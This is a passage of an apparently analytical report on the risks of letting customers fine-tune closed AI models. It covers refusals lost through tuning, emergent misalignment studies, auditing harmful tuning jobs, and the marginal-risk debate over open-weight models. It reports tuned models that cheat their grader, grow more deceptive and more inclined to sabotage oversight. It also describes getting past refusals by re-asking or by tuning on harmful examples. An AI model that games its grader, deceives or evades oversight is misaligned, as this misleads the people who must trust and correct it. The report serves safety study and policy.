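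Reinforcement fine-tuning requires a reliable way to score a model's attempts, but not example answers. A computer can check within seconds whether a piece of attack software works, while checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. Tuning therefore seems more likely to add dangerous skill in hacking than in biology or chemistry, though this is an inference from how the method works. A well-funded state programme, however, would have the experts and laboratories needed to check work in biology or chemistry.

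Tuning can also make a model less capable. When Qi and colleagues trained for longer on Alpaca, harmful answers did not keep rising, probably because the overtrained model had also become worse at answering harmful requests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow datasets and tested them on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions. Two of the models lost about six points on average, but the other six stayed within two points of their original scores, so neither attackers nor developers should assume that tuning will make a model much less capable.

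### Changes nobody asked for

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to someone who wanted quick money. A version tuned on secure code did not. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions the group had chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often misalignment occurs, although even that rate would be intolerable in a product that thousands of people use.

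In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training data other than bad code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it misaligned in this way, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but tuning on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user short of money rob a bank.

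Reinforcement learning can do the same. When Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, it became misaligned in areas outside its training, although the grader had shown it no wrong answers to copy. Rewarding cheating on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it did make the model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Mako's model also learned to cheat its grader. A customer that missed such cheating might end up with a model that writes bad kernels and is also more prone to deception and sabotage.

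The most likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pre-training text, and that tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looking for those that grew stronger with bad tuning. They identified ten that controlled the effect and called the strongest a "toxic persona". Turning that feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in a misaligned model suppressed the bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a small set of such internal directions throughout tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

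The origin of a customer's data seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the features responsible for misalignment back to web pages about villains and domination. Tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but tuning on questions and answers they generated from the same pages did.

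This is reassuring for the hospital, whose staff wrote its notes and codes, but less so for the many customers who have a model write their training data. OpenAI's guide suggests training a smaller model on a large model's best answers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model's output can pass on misalignment even after filtering.

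Not every model is susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on twelve open-weight models, compared each with a copy tuned on secure code, and ran each test twice. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more affected.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not have seen a threshold at 200 billion. They also used a wider range of bad data. Their measure compares how often a model shows a given bad behaviour before tuning, $r$, and after it, $r'$:

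$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the behaviour is as common as it can be. If a model deceives in 10% of answers before tuning and 55% after, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The average over eight behaviours and thirteen datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result is possibly so low because the adapters could reach only part of the model's unusual design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in a separate experiment on risky financial data, the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7%.

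The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least. Developers may be getting better at preventing emergent misalignment, but two models are too few to be sure. Of the eight behaviours, willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose least, by no more than 0.176 on average in any model. Emergent misalignment seems more likely to harm the customer's own users, who may get deceptive or dangerous advice, than to help someone build mass-casualty weapons.

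### What the host can still do

A host that screens training data for harmful content will still let through the harmless data that eroded refusals in Qi's experiment.

The host can also change the training. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into their 100 harmful ones, and the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst harmfulness score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals cut the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. In both cases, the model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

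Emergent misalignment may be easier to prevent. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models learned the task first and became misaligned later, so stopping training in between avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the task learning. That point usually came well before the end of the first pass through the data. OpenAI saves checkpoints only at the end of each pass, which would often be too late, but it could save them more often. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead used a much lower learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned model afterwards with about 200 harmless examples.

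Testing the tuned model can show that its refusals have gone, whether an attacker removed them deliberately or a school did so by accident. But the choice of test questions limits what it can show. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from Betley's group, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A host that relies on a single score could pass a model that has become markedly more deceptive.

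Filters on the model's answers don't depend on its weights, so tuning can't weaken them the way it weakens refusals. The host can run the same filter on a tuned model as on the original and hold back an answer until it passes. The host can also close accounts. When OpenAI is confident that a violation has occurred, it blocks the individual user's identifier from its models. A customer that serves many people through one account has to make sure a blocked person doesn't return under another identifier.

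The best automated auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught only 56.2% of harmful tuning jobs when set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

### What the checks cost honest customers

Harmful jobs are presumably rare, so even with a 1% false alarm rate, most flagged jobs would be honest. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tuning jobs are harmful. An auditor with those error rates would flag about 6 of the 10, along with about 100 honest jobs, so about 19 out of 20 flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. The host must then pay people to review the flagged jobs, which means reading customers' data, or reject them all and lose the business. If one job in ten were harmful, most of the alarms would be real, so the value of a check depends on who is allowed to apply as well as on its accuracy.

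Customers have complained on OpenAI's forum about rejected fine-tuning jobs. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 said that a job had failed for "harassment" although the training data taught the model a small programming language. OpenAI's support told him it had not charged him, but by then he had spent a week trying to get another job past file validation. This is only his side of the story. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher who studies political discourse said OpenAI had rejected training files for GPT-4o mini, including a public dataset of short political statements. Another user said it had become "effectively impossible" to tune a model on examples of content moderation.

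That last complaint points to a conflict, since a company that wants a model to recognise threats has to train it on examples of threats. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described having this problem with Microsoft. Microsoft had already approved her organisation to modify the filters on its deployed models, but the check on training data still rejected the organisation's file for violence, flagging the examples the classifier needed.

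Some fine-tuning jobs fail for reasons unrelated to their content. One customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's test now failed it with the same settings, and a reply said OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a repeat. Another, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, lost three finished jobs when the safety test crashed. Blocks on individual users can be harder to undo, since OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. Nobody outside the companies knows how common these problems are, because people whose jobs go through have no reason to post.

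### Test scores and real attacks

Nearly all of these experiments score answers to test questions, usually with another language model as the judge. Qi and colleagues' worst score means that GPT-4 rated an answer as breaking the rules. It doesn't mean that the answer was correct, that it went beyond what a search engine would find, or that anyone could have acted on it. To learn that, researchers would have to test whether people with the tuned model got further with a dangerous task than people without it.

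The judges can also make mistakes. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, the models' scores agreed only moderately. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different companies, but ran the training only once for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

The experiments also don't show whether criminals have used hosted tuning. They establish that in 2023 a customer could buy a largely unrestrained GPT-3.5 Turbo for twenty cents, but the people doing the tuning were researchers. The companies are better placed to know whether attackers have done the same, though their records may be incomplete. Microsoft, for instance, doesn't store training data when it tests a tuned model. Attackers are unlikely to publicize their attempts, whether or not their files are accepted, so a lack of public cases would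 be weak evidence that nobody has tried.

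## How much risk a closed model adds when open models can be tuned

A developer that won't let customers tune its best model can't stop them from tuning another developer's. An attacker can download a strong open-weight model, train out its refusals and run it on rented machines. On this view, withholding tuning only makes attackers switch models, while legitimate customers such as hospitals lose something useful.

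That conclusion holds only if some open model is about as good at the dangerous task as the closed one, the attacker can tune it, and the developer is right to count only harm that would not have happened otherwise. Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Estimates of how many attackers could tune an open model are mostly guesswork. People also disagree about which harms a developer should count, and benchmarks won't settle that because the dispute is about ethics and incentives.

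### Marginal risk

The comparison was first used to judge open models, with closed models treated as the safe alternative. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, described how people could misuse open models for disinformation, targeted email fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, answered that society already faced all of these risks without open models. They argued that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search.

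To estimate the added risk, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that harm already happens, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then asks how much risk the model adds, how easily society could defend against it, and which assumptions the answer rests on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models raise the risk.

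They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the new models too. But they judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, largely because of fine-tuning. People could tune an open image model to produce pictures of one particular person, and once someone shared the tuned model, others could use it without any skill.

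Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, citing an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Kapoor's framework can therefore be applied in reverse, to assess how much risk a tunable closed model adds when tunable open models already exist. It can't settle the decision, because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and misses harms nobody has thought of.

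The US government took up the idea a few months later, in a report on open weights that President Biden's 2023 order on AI had requested from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is larger for a powerful open model than for a powerful closed one, larger than for weaker models and ordinary technology, and larger than what open models already released have created. It includes the last condition because nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction works best on models that are still unreleased.

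NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor open models, including by measuring how long they take to match closed ones. It also noted that researchers mostly test models that have already been released, so evidence of a danger may appear only after the dangerous model is out.

NTIA wrote in its report that comparing marginal risk doesn't make it wise to "distribute an unsafe open model as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". NTIA wanted the comparison to prevent unfairly strict rules for open models. A closed developer that uses it to justify looser checks is using it for a different purpose.

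### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the strongest open model available and looked for the latest date on which that model was at least level with the best closed model of the time. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

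That test is generous because an open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still pass. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, which may serve them in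 degraded form.

General capability is a poor guide to what an attacker gains, so estimates of hacking ability matter more here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

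AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was never at the cyber frontier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The test also can't distinguish a model that is bad at hacking from one that is bad at following a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to elicit their best performance.

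Newer figures exist, though so far only as one-line summaries on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which don't explain the methods.

| Estimate | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
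| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, index of several tests | 6 to 7 |

Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the last rows don't show that the gap is widening. For hacking, a reasonable summary is a gap of four to seven months through most of 2026.

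The gap also depends on the stage of hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its next model, specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. A joint British and American test found a larger gap at that stage for Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on exploits. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

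So the first premise, that there is an open model about as good as the closed one, is false for the most capable closed models and nearly true for those slightly less capable. Measuring the lag in months can mislead, because the added risk depends on what the closed models learned to do in those months. If they only became a bit more reliable, an attacker loses little by using the open model. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. An attacker who needed one of the new abilities would have had no open substitute at the time.

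Letting customers tune an older closed model seems to add little risk, because attackers can download a stronger open model for free and tune that instead. On Epoch's index in May, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers could tune, scored 137.6, and even the first GPT-5 scored only 150.0. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google lets customers tune, scored 156.3, so at that time it probably did offer attackers more than Kimi K2.6.

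None of these estimates compares tuned closed models with tuned open models, which is the comparison the argument depends on. They also leave out biology and chemistry, where the worst harms are, and AISI warns against extending its results beyond hacking.

### What an attacker needs to tune an open model

For many purposes an attacker doesn't have to tune an open model. AISI reports that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering software, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits. If tuning only gives an attacker a model that doesn't refuse, open models already provide that.

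To add skill to an open model by tuning it, an attacker needs training data or a grader, as with a closed model, but must also supply the machines. GLM-5.3 Flash, the lighter version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte each still leaves 160 gigabytes. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year or less, so someone working at home is further behind than the table shows.

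A misuser can rent machines to tune an open model, or pay a company that tunes open models for its customers. Together AI offers adapters or full retraining, with supervised or preference tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers Tinker, which runs the customer's own training procedure on the company's machines. These services remove most of the difference in skill and hardware between tuning a closed model and tuning an open one. They were built for honest customers, and a hospital that couldn't tune a closed model might well use one. But a misuser who does so has an account and a payment on record, as with a closed model, and has sent the training file to a company that could read it.

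A misuser therefore has to choose between tuning a closed model, which is easier but leaves traces, and tuning an open one, which is harder but doesn't. The weakest number in the debate is how many misusers would manage the harder route. NTIA expected that tuning for cyberattacks would most help groups that attack often enough to have good training data and places to practise. Such groups can probably also run a large model themselves. A lone amateur may not be able to, and without a tuned closed model might have only an untuned open one, or nothing.

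### A worked example

The harm that a closed model adds when its developer opens it to tuning is roughly

$$\text{added harm} = N \times q \times (h_c - h_o)$$

where $N$ is the number of misusers who apply, $q$ is the share who get through the checks, $h_c$ is the average harm one of them does with the tuned closed model, and $h_o$ is the average harm the same person would do with the best tuned open model. The term in brackets plays the part of $u$, the harm beyond other tools, in the formula for lost refusals.

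The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 misusers apply in a year and 10%, or 20, get through. With the tuned closed model, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million per misuser. With the best tuned open model, the chance is 0.8 in 1,000 and the expected harm is $800,000. The closed model therefore adds $200,000 of expected harm per misuser, or $4 million in total. If customers gain $10 million from the service, the developer should offer it.

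If the open model is instead much worse for the purpose and gives each misuser a chance of only 0.2 in 1,000, the closed model adds $800,000 of expected damage per misuser, or $16 million altogether, and the developer should not offer it. With the closed model, the 20 misusers do an expected $20 million of damage in both cases, but here they would have done only $4 million of it with the open model.

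The answer changes at a gap of 0.5 in 1,000, because 20 misusers times that gap times $1 billion equals $10 million. So a developer in this position needs to know whether the best tuned open model is more or less than half as dangerous as its own. Knowing that open models trail by "four months" isn't enough to determine that.

Better checks would also change the result: with the wide gap of 0.8 in 1,000, cutting the share of misusers who get through from 10% to 6% lowers the added harm to $9.6 million, just under the customers' gain. But 10% may already be optimistic, because the best automated auditor in the experiment on detecting harmful tuning jobs missed 43.8% of them. If it were the only check, about 88 misusers would get through, and even the narrow gap of 0.2 in 1,000 would add about $17.5 million in harm.

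The example so far assumes that every misuser could tune the open model. If half of them couldn't and would do no harm without the closed model, the average chance in the first case would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in 1,000. The gap would then be 0.6 in 1,000 and the added harm $12 million, so the offer would no longer look safe. The skill and hardware that misusers no longer need when tuning is hosted can therefore matter as much as the quality of the models.

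The customers' $10 million gain should be counted the same way as the harm, by how much the closed model adds over an open one, though people who argue for opening models tend to forget this. If an attacker can get nearly the same thing from an open model, perhaps the hospital can too, and then it also gains little from the closed one. NTIA counted both benefits and risks in this marginal way. The two may not shrink equally, since a security firm's next-best option may be excellent while an attacker's is poor, or the reverse. But anyone who discounts the harm because attackers could use an open model must also discount the benefit to customers who could do the same.

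Multiplying probability by cost gives a 1 in 1,000 risk of a billion-dollar attack the same weight as a certain loss of $1 million. A developer might reasonably be more averse to the attack than to the certain loss, and the gap it could accept would then be smaller.

### Records, and where refused misusers go

The formula can also give a negative result, because a host has records of what its customers do and can act on them, while someone who tunes a downloaded model at home leaves no such records. If the host in the example stops 3 in 10 of the attacks that its tuned model would otherwise help with, each misuser's chance of success falls from 1 to 0.7 in 1,000. That is below the 0.8 they would have had with the open model, so the service reduces expected harm by $2 million. On this reasoning, withholding tuning sends misusers to open models, where no host can monitor them.

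This reasoning depends on misusers choosing a model whose developer can monitor them. Those who worry about being caught have good reason to use an open model whatever the closed developer offers, so those who choose the closed model will include many careless people who were less likely to succeed anyway. There is very little public evidence on how misusers choose. A developer that refuses to offer tuning can also still detect misuse, because most misusers of a closed model will use it through ordinary requests, which the developer sees.

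A host can have records of an attack and still not spot it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that looking for vulnerabilities with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse, so a host has to tell attackers from security staff who send very similar requests. This gets somewhat easier when the host can follow a customer over months.

A host's screening and added safety training are imperfect, but the host can keep improving them, while NTIA noted that such methods don't reliably work once anyone has the weights. The host's records also make a tuned closed model less dangerous than its raw capability suggests. It is much more doubtful that they make opening the strongest models to tuning a net gain for safety, because that would require a large share of serious attackers to be careless.

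### Many small additions

Even if every developer correctly estimated the risk its own model adds, the total risk across the industry could become dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring added risk. A pre-AI baseline is the world with, say, only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. The paper also reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

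With the invented figures, the risk grows quickly. Suppose an open model gives each of the 200 misusers a chance of 0.2 in 1,000, and developers allow themselves to release any model that raises that chance by no more than 0.2 in 1,000 over the best model already out. After ten open releases that each add the full amount, the chance is 2.2 in 1,000. Open models have no checks to get through, so all 200 misusers can use them, and the expected harm rises from $40 million to $440 million, even though no release added more than $40 million.

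Hosted tuning of a closed model doesn't directly raise $h_o$, because nobody can download the result, but the tuned model becomes one of the existing systems that the next developer can cite as a baseline. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar effect with open-weight models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after concluding that they weren't substantially more dangerous than what already existed, a baseline that Transformer called a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. They may have run tests without publishing them, but their releases still moved the baseline, so the developers that publish the least about their testing now help to set it.

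*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors have done so. It argues that relaxing them leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, accidental harm from a model that gives bad medical advice grows with the number of people using it, whatever other models exist. The same reasoning applies when a customer erodes a model's refusals by mistake. A school that can't tune a closed model might tune an open one and lose the refusals there instead, but many schools would just use the closed model as it came. The paper also describes how standards can weaken, either suddenly, when one company's defection prompts many others to loosen theirs together, or in steps too small for anyone to notice.

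*Marginal risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, rejects the marginal-risk approach on moral grounds. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that this covers putting everyone's lives at risk, and adds that developers ought to be coordinating on what not to build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says however that a fixed baseline, though consistent, could handicap a careful developer when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also says that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", and it leaves the choice between them open. Its members would gain from a moving baseline, though the handicap is real too.

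Measuring a closed model's added risk against current open models gives the better forecast of what one developer's decision will do this year. It is a bad rule for all developers to follow, because each one's caution then depends on the least cautious one. Reporting the risk against a fixed baseline as well would take little extra work and would show how far the total had drifted. The argument that open models already pose a similar risk is weakest for the developers with the most capable models, which no open model has yet matched.

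A comparison made only on the day of release can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people can keep tuning an open model afterwards, and it recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new comparison. A host that repeats the comparison can then close a model to tuning, or allow tuning of an older one once open models have surpassed it.

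### Mistral's defence of open weights, and the case for restricting them

The French developer Mistral releases models as open weights. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave it a failing grade for safety. Mistral had not answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the company's reply that the grading method penalised open models. Mistral said its business customers decide how to tune and deploy a model and can build in the controls their work requires. It also saw a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

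Kapoor and colleagues had made that case more fully. A closed developer decides alone what a model may do in every country and profession that uses it, while an open model lets others decide differently. Researchers who need a model without filters, for example to simulate how toxic speech spreads, can't get one from most closed developers. AISI, which is wary of releasing hacking tools, lists as a benefit of open models that providers can't change or retire them while people are still using them. This benefit is relevant to customers whose tuned versions of OpenAI's models are about to stop working.

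Mistral's answer is persuasive about honest businesses but doesn't address people who download a model to remove its controls. Defenders of openness argue that open models also help protect against attackers. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a security test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic, Papadatos, who calls this claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

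Recent evidence supports his worry about speed. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no evidence of malicious users automating the search for vulnerabilities with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This was a test by Epoch's researchers and doesn't measure how many real attacks occur, but it makes the 2024 judgement of low marginal risk look out of date.

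Those who want restrictions mostly argue that releasing weights can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which developers earn a more open release by rigorously assessing the risks and demonstrating safety, but it finds no agreed standard for when to release weights. Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners early access and delaying the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. The delay gave defenders a head start but does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

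NTIA said that going further and restricting the release of weights would make advanced models harder for outsiders to study, might drive researchers and investment abroad, and wouldn't bind other countries that can build such models. The last point has become stronger since 2024, because the open models that lead in the tests described here come from Chinese companies, and American restrictions wouldn't apply to them.

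A rule that did reach open-model developers would make a closed developer's own restrictions matter more. If the best open model stopped improving while closed ones continued to, $h_o$ would stay the same and $h_c$ would rise, so tuning access to the newest closed model would add more harm each year. If open releases continue at the present pace, refusing to let customers tune a model delays attackers' access to each new ability by some months. In either case, nobody can withdraw models already released, such as GLM-5.3, so attackers would keep the abilities those models give them under any later restriction.

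## What developers have let customers tune since 2023

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all let customers fine-tune closed models, but they differ in which models they have offered. OpenAI let every paying customer tune its best model in August 2024, but a year later it kept the GPT-5 family out of public tuning. It will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Google's cloud customers could tune its top model in 2025, but in 2026 Google announced tuning only for its lighter Flash and Flash-Lite models. Anthropic has offered tuning for one small model, through Amazon.

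The table lists each offer next to the developer's best model at the time. "General availability" is the vendors' term for a finished product with full support, which often follows a preview.

| Date | Model opened to tuning | Developer's best model then | Who could tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Any developer using OpenAI's service |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A limited group |
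| 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | A larger Claude model | Customers of Amazon Bedrock |
| By July 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4, on Microsoft's cloud | GPT-4o | Microsoft's customers, in public preview |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | GPT-4o | All paying customers |
| 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and o4-mini | o3, then GPT-5 from August | Customers of OpenAI's service |
| By November 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's cloud customers |
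| May 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's cloud customers, in preview |
| June 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's cloud customers, in preview |
| October 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 Argon | Google's cloud customers, general availability |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 models | Google's cloud customers, general availability |

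### OpenAI opens its best model

OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on August 22, 2023, promoting it as a way to improve quality and cut costs. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI adds fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), the company said developers could make the model "perform better for their use cases", and that in early tests a tuned version had matched or beaten untuned GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. OpenAI also said early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training instructions into the model instead of sending them with each request.

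At launch, OpenAI screened customers' training data with its moderation software and a second check that used GPT-4, to "preserve the default model's safety features". Later that year, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model through the service on ten harmful examples, and it lost most of its refusals, so the screening did not yet preserve those features.

Customers still adopted the service. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations, including the job site Indeed, had trained hundreds of thousands of models, which is too many for anyone to review by hand.

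OpenAI planned from the start to let customers tune stronger models. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to tuning, it promised GPT-4 tuning for that autumn. It also named Scale, a company that prepares data and models for businesses, as a preferred partner, and said the aim was to help companies tune "our most advanced models" on their own data. GPT-4 tuning arrived in November 2023, but only for a limited group. Wider access came through Microsoft, which offered GPT-4 tuning in public preview by July 2024, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, though by then OpenAI was already selling the newer GPT-4o.

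On August 20, 2024, OpenAI let all customers on paid tiers fine-tune GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes fine-tuning for GPT-4o customization generally available* (2024) called it the company's flagship model, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-4o fine tuning* (2024) called it the company's best. OpenAI said it was responding to demand, as GPT-4o tuning was among the features developers had requested most. It also gave each customer a million free training tokens a day until September 23. The hospital from the first section could have used them to train on about a thousand 1,000-token notes a day.

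In the announcement, OpenAI also showed a public ranking of systems that turn questions into database queries. A system built on GPT-4o came first with 71.83%, compared with 92.96% for people. One built on an IBM code model with 34 billion weights came second, a point and a half behind. For that task, at least, a company without access to GPT-4o could have come close with a model it could download.

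By this time OpenAI had gone beyond screening training data, and said that it also continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. When it later let customers tune GPT-4o on images as well as text, it again offered this to all developers on paid tiers, with the same tests and monitoring. OpenAI evidently judged these checks sufficient for its strongest model at the time, and for customers it knew only by their accounts. This is an inference from what OpenAI did, because it listed the checks in its announcement without explaining why they were enough.

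OpenAI's open offer also let outside researchers study what tuning does to a leading closed model, a benefit the company did not advertise. Jan Betley's group found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without access to its weights.

### The GPT-5 family stays closed

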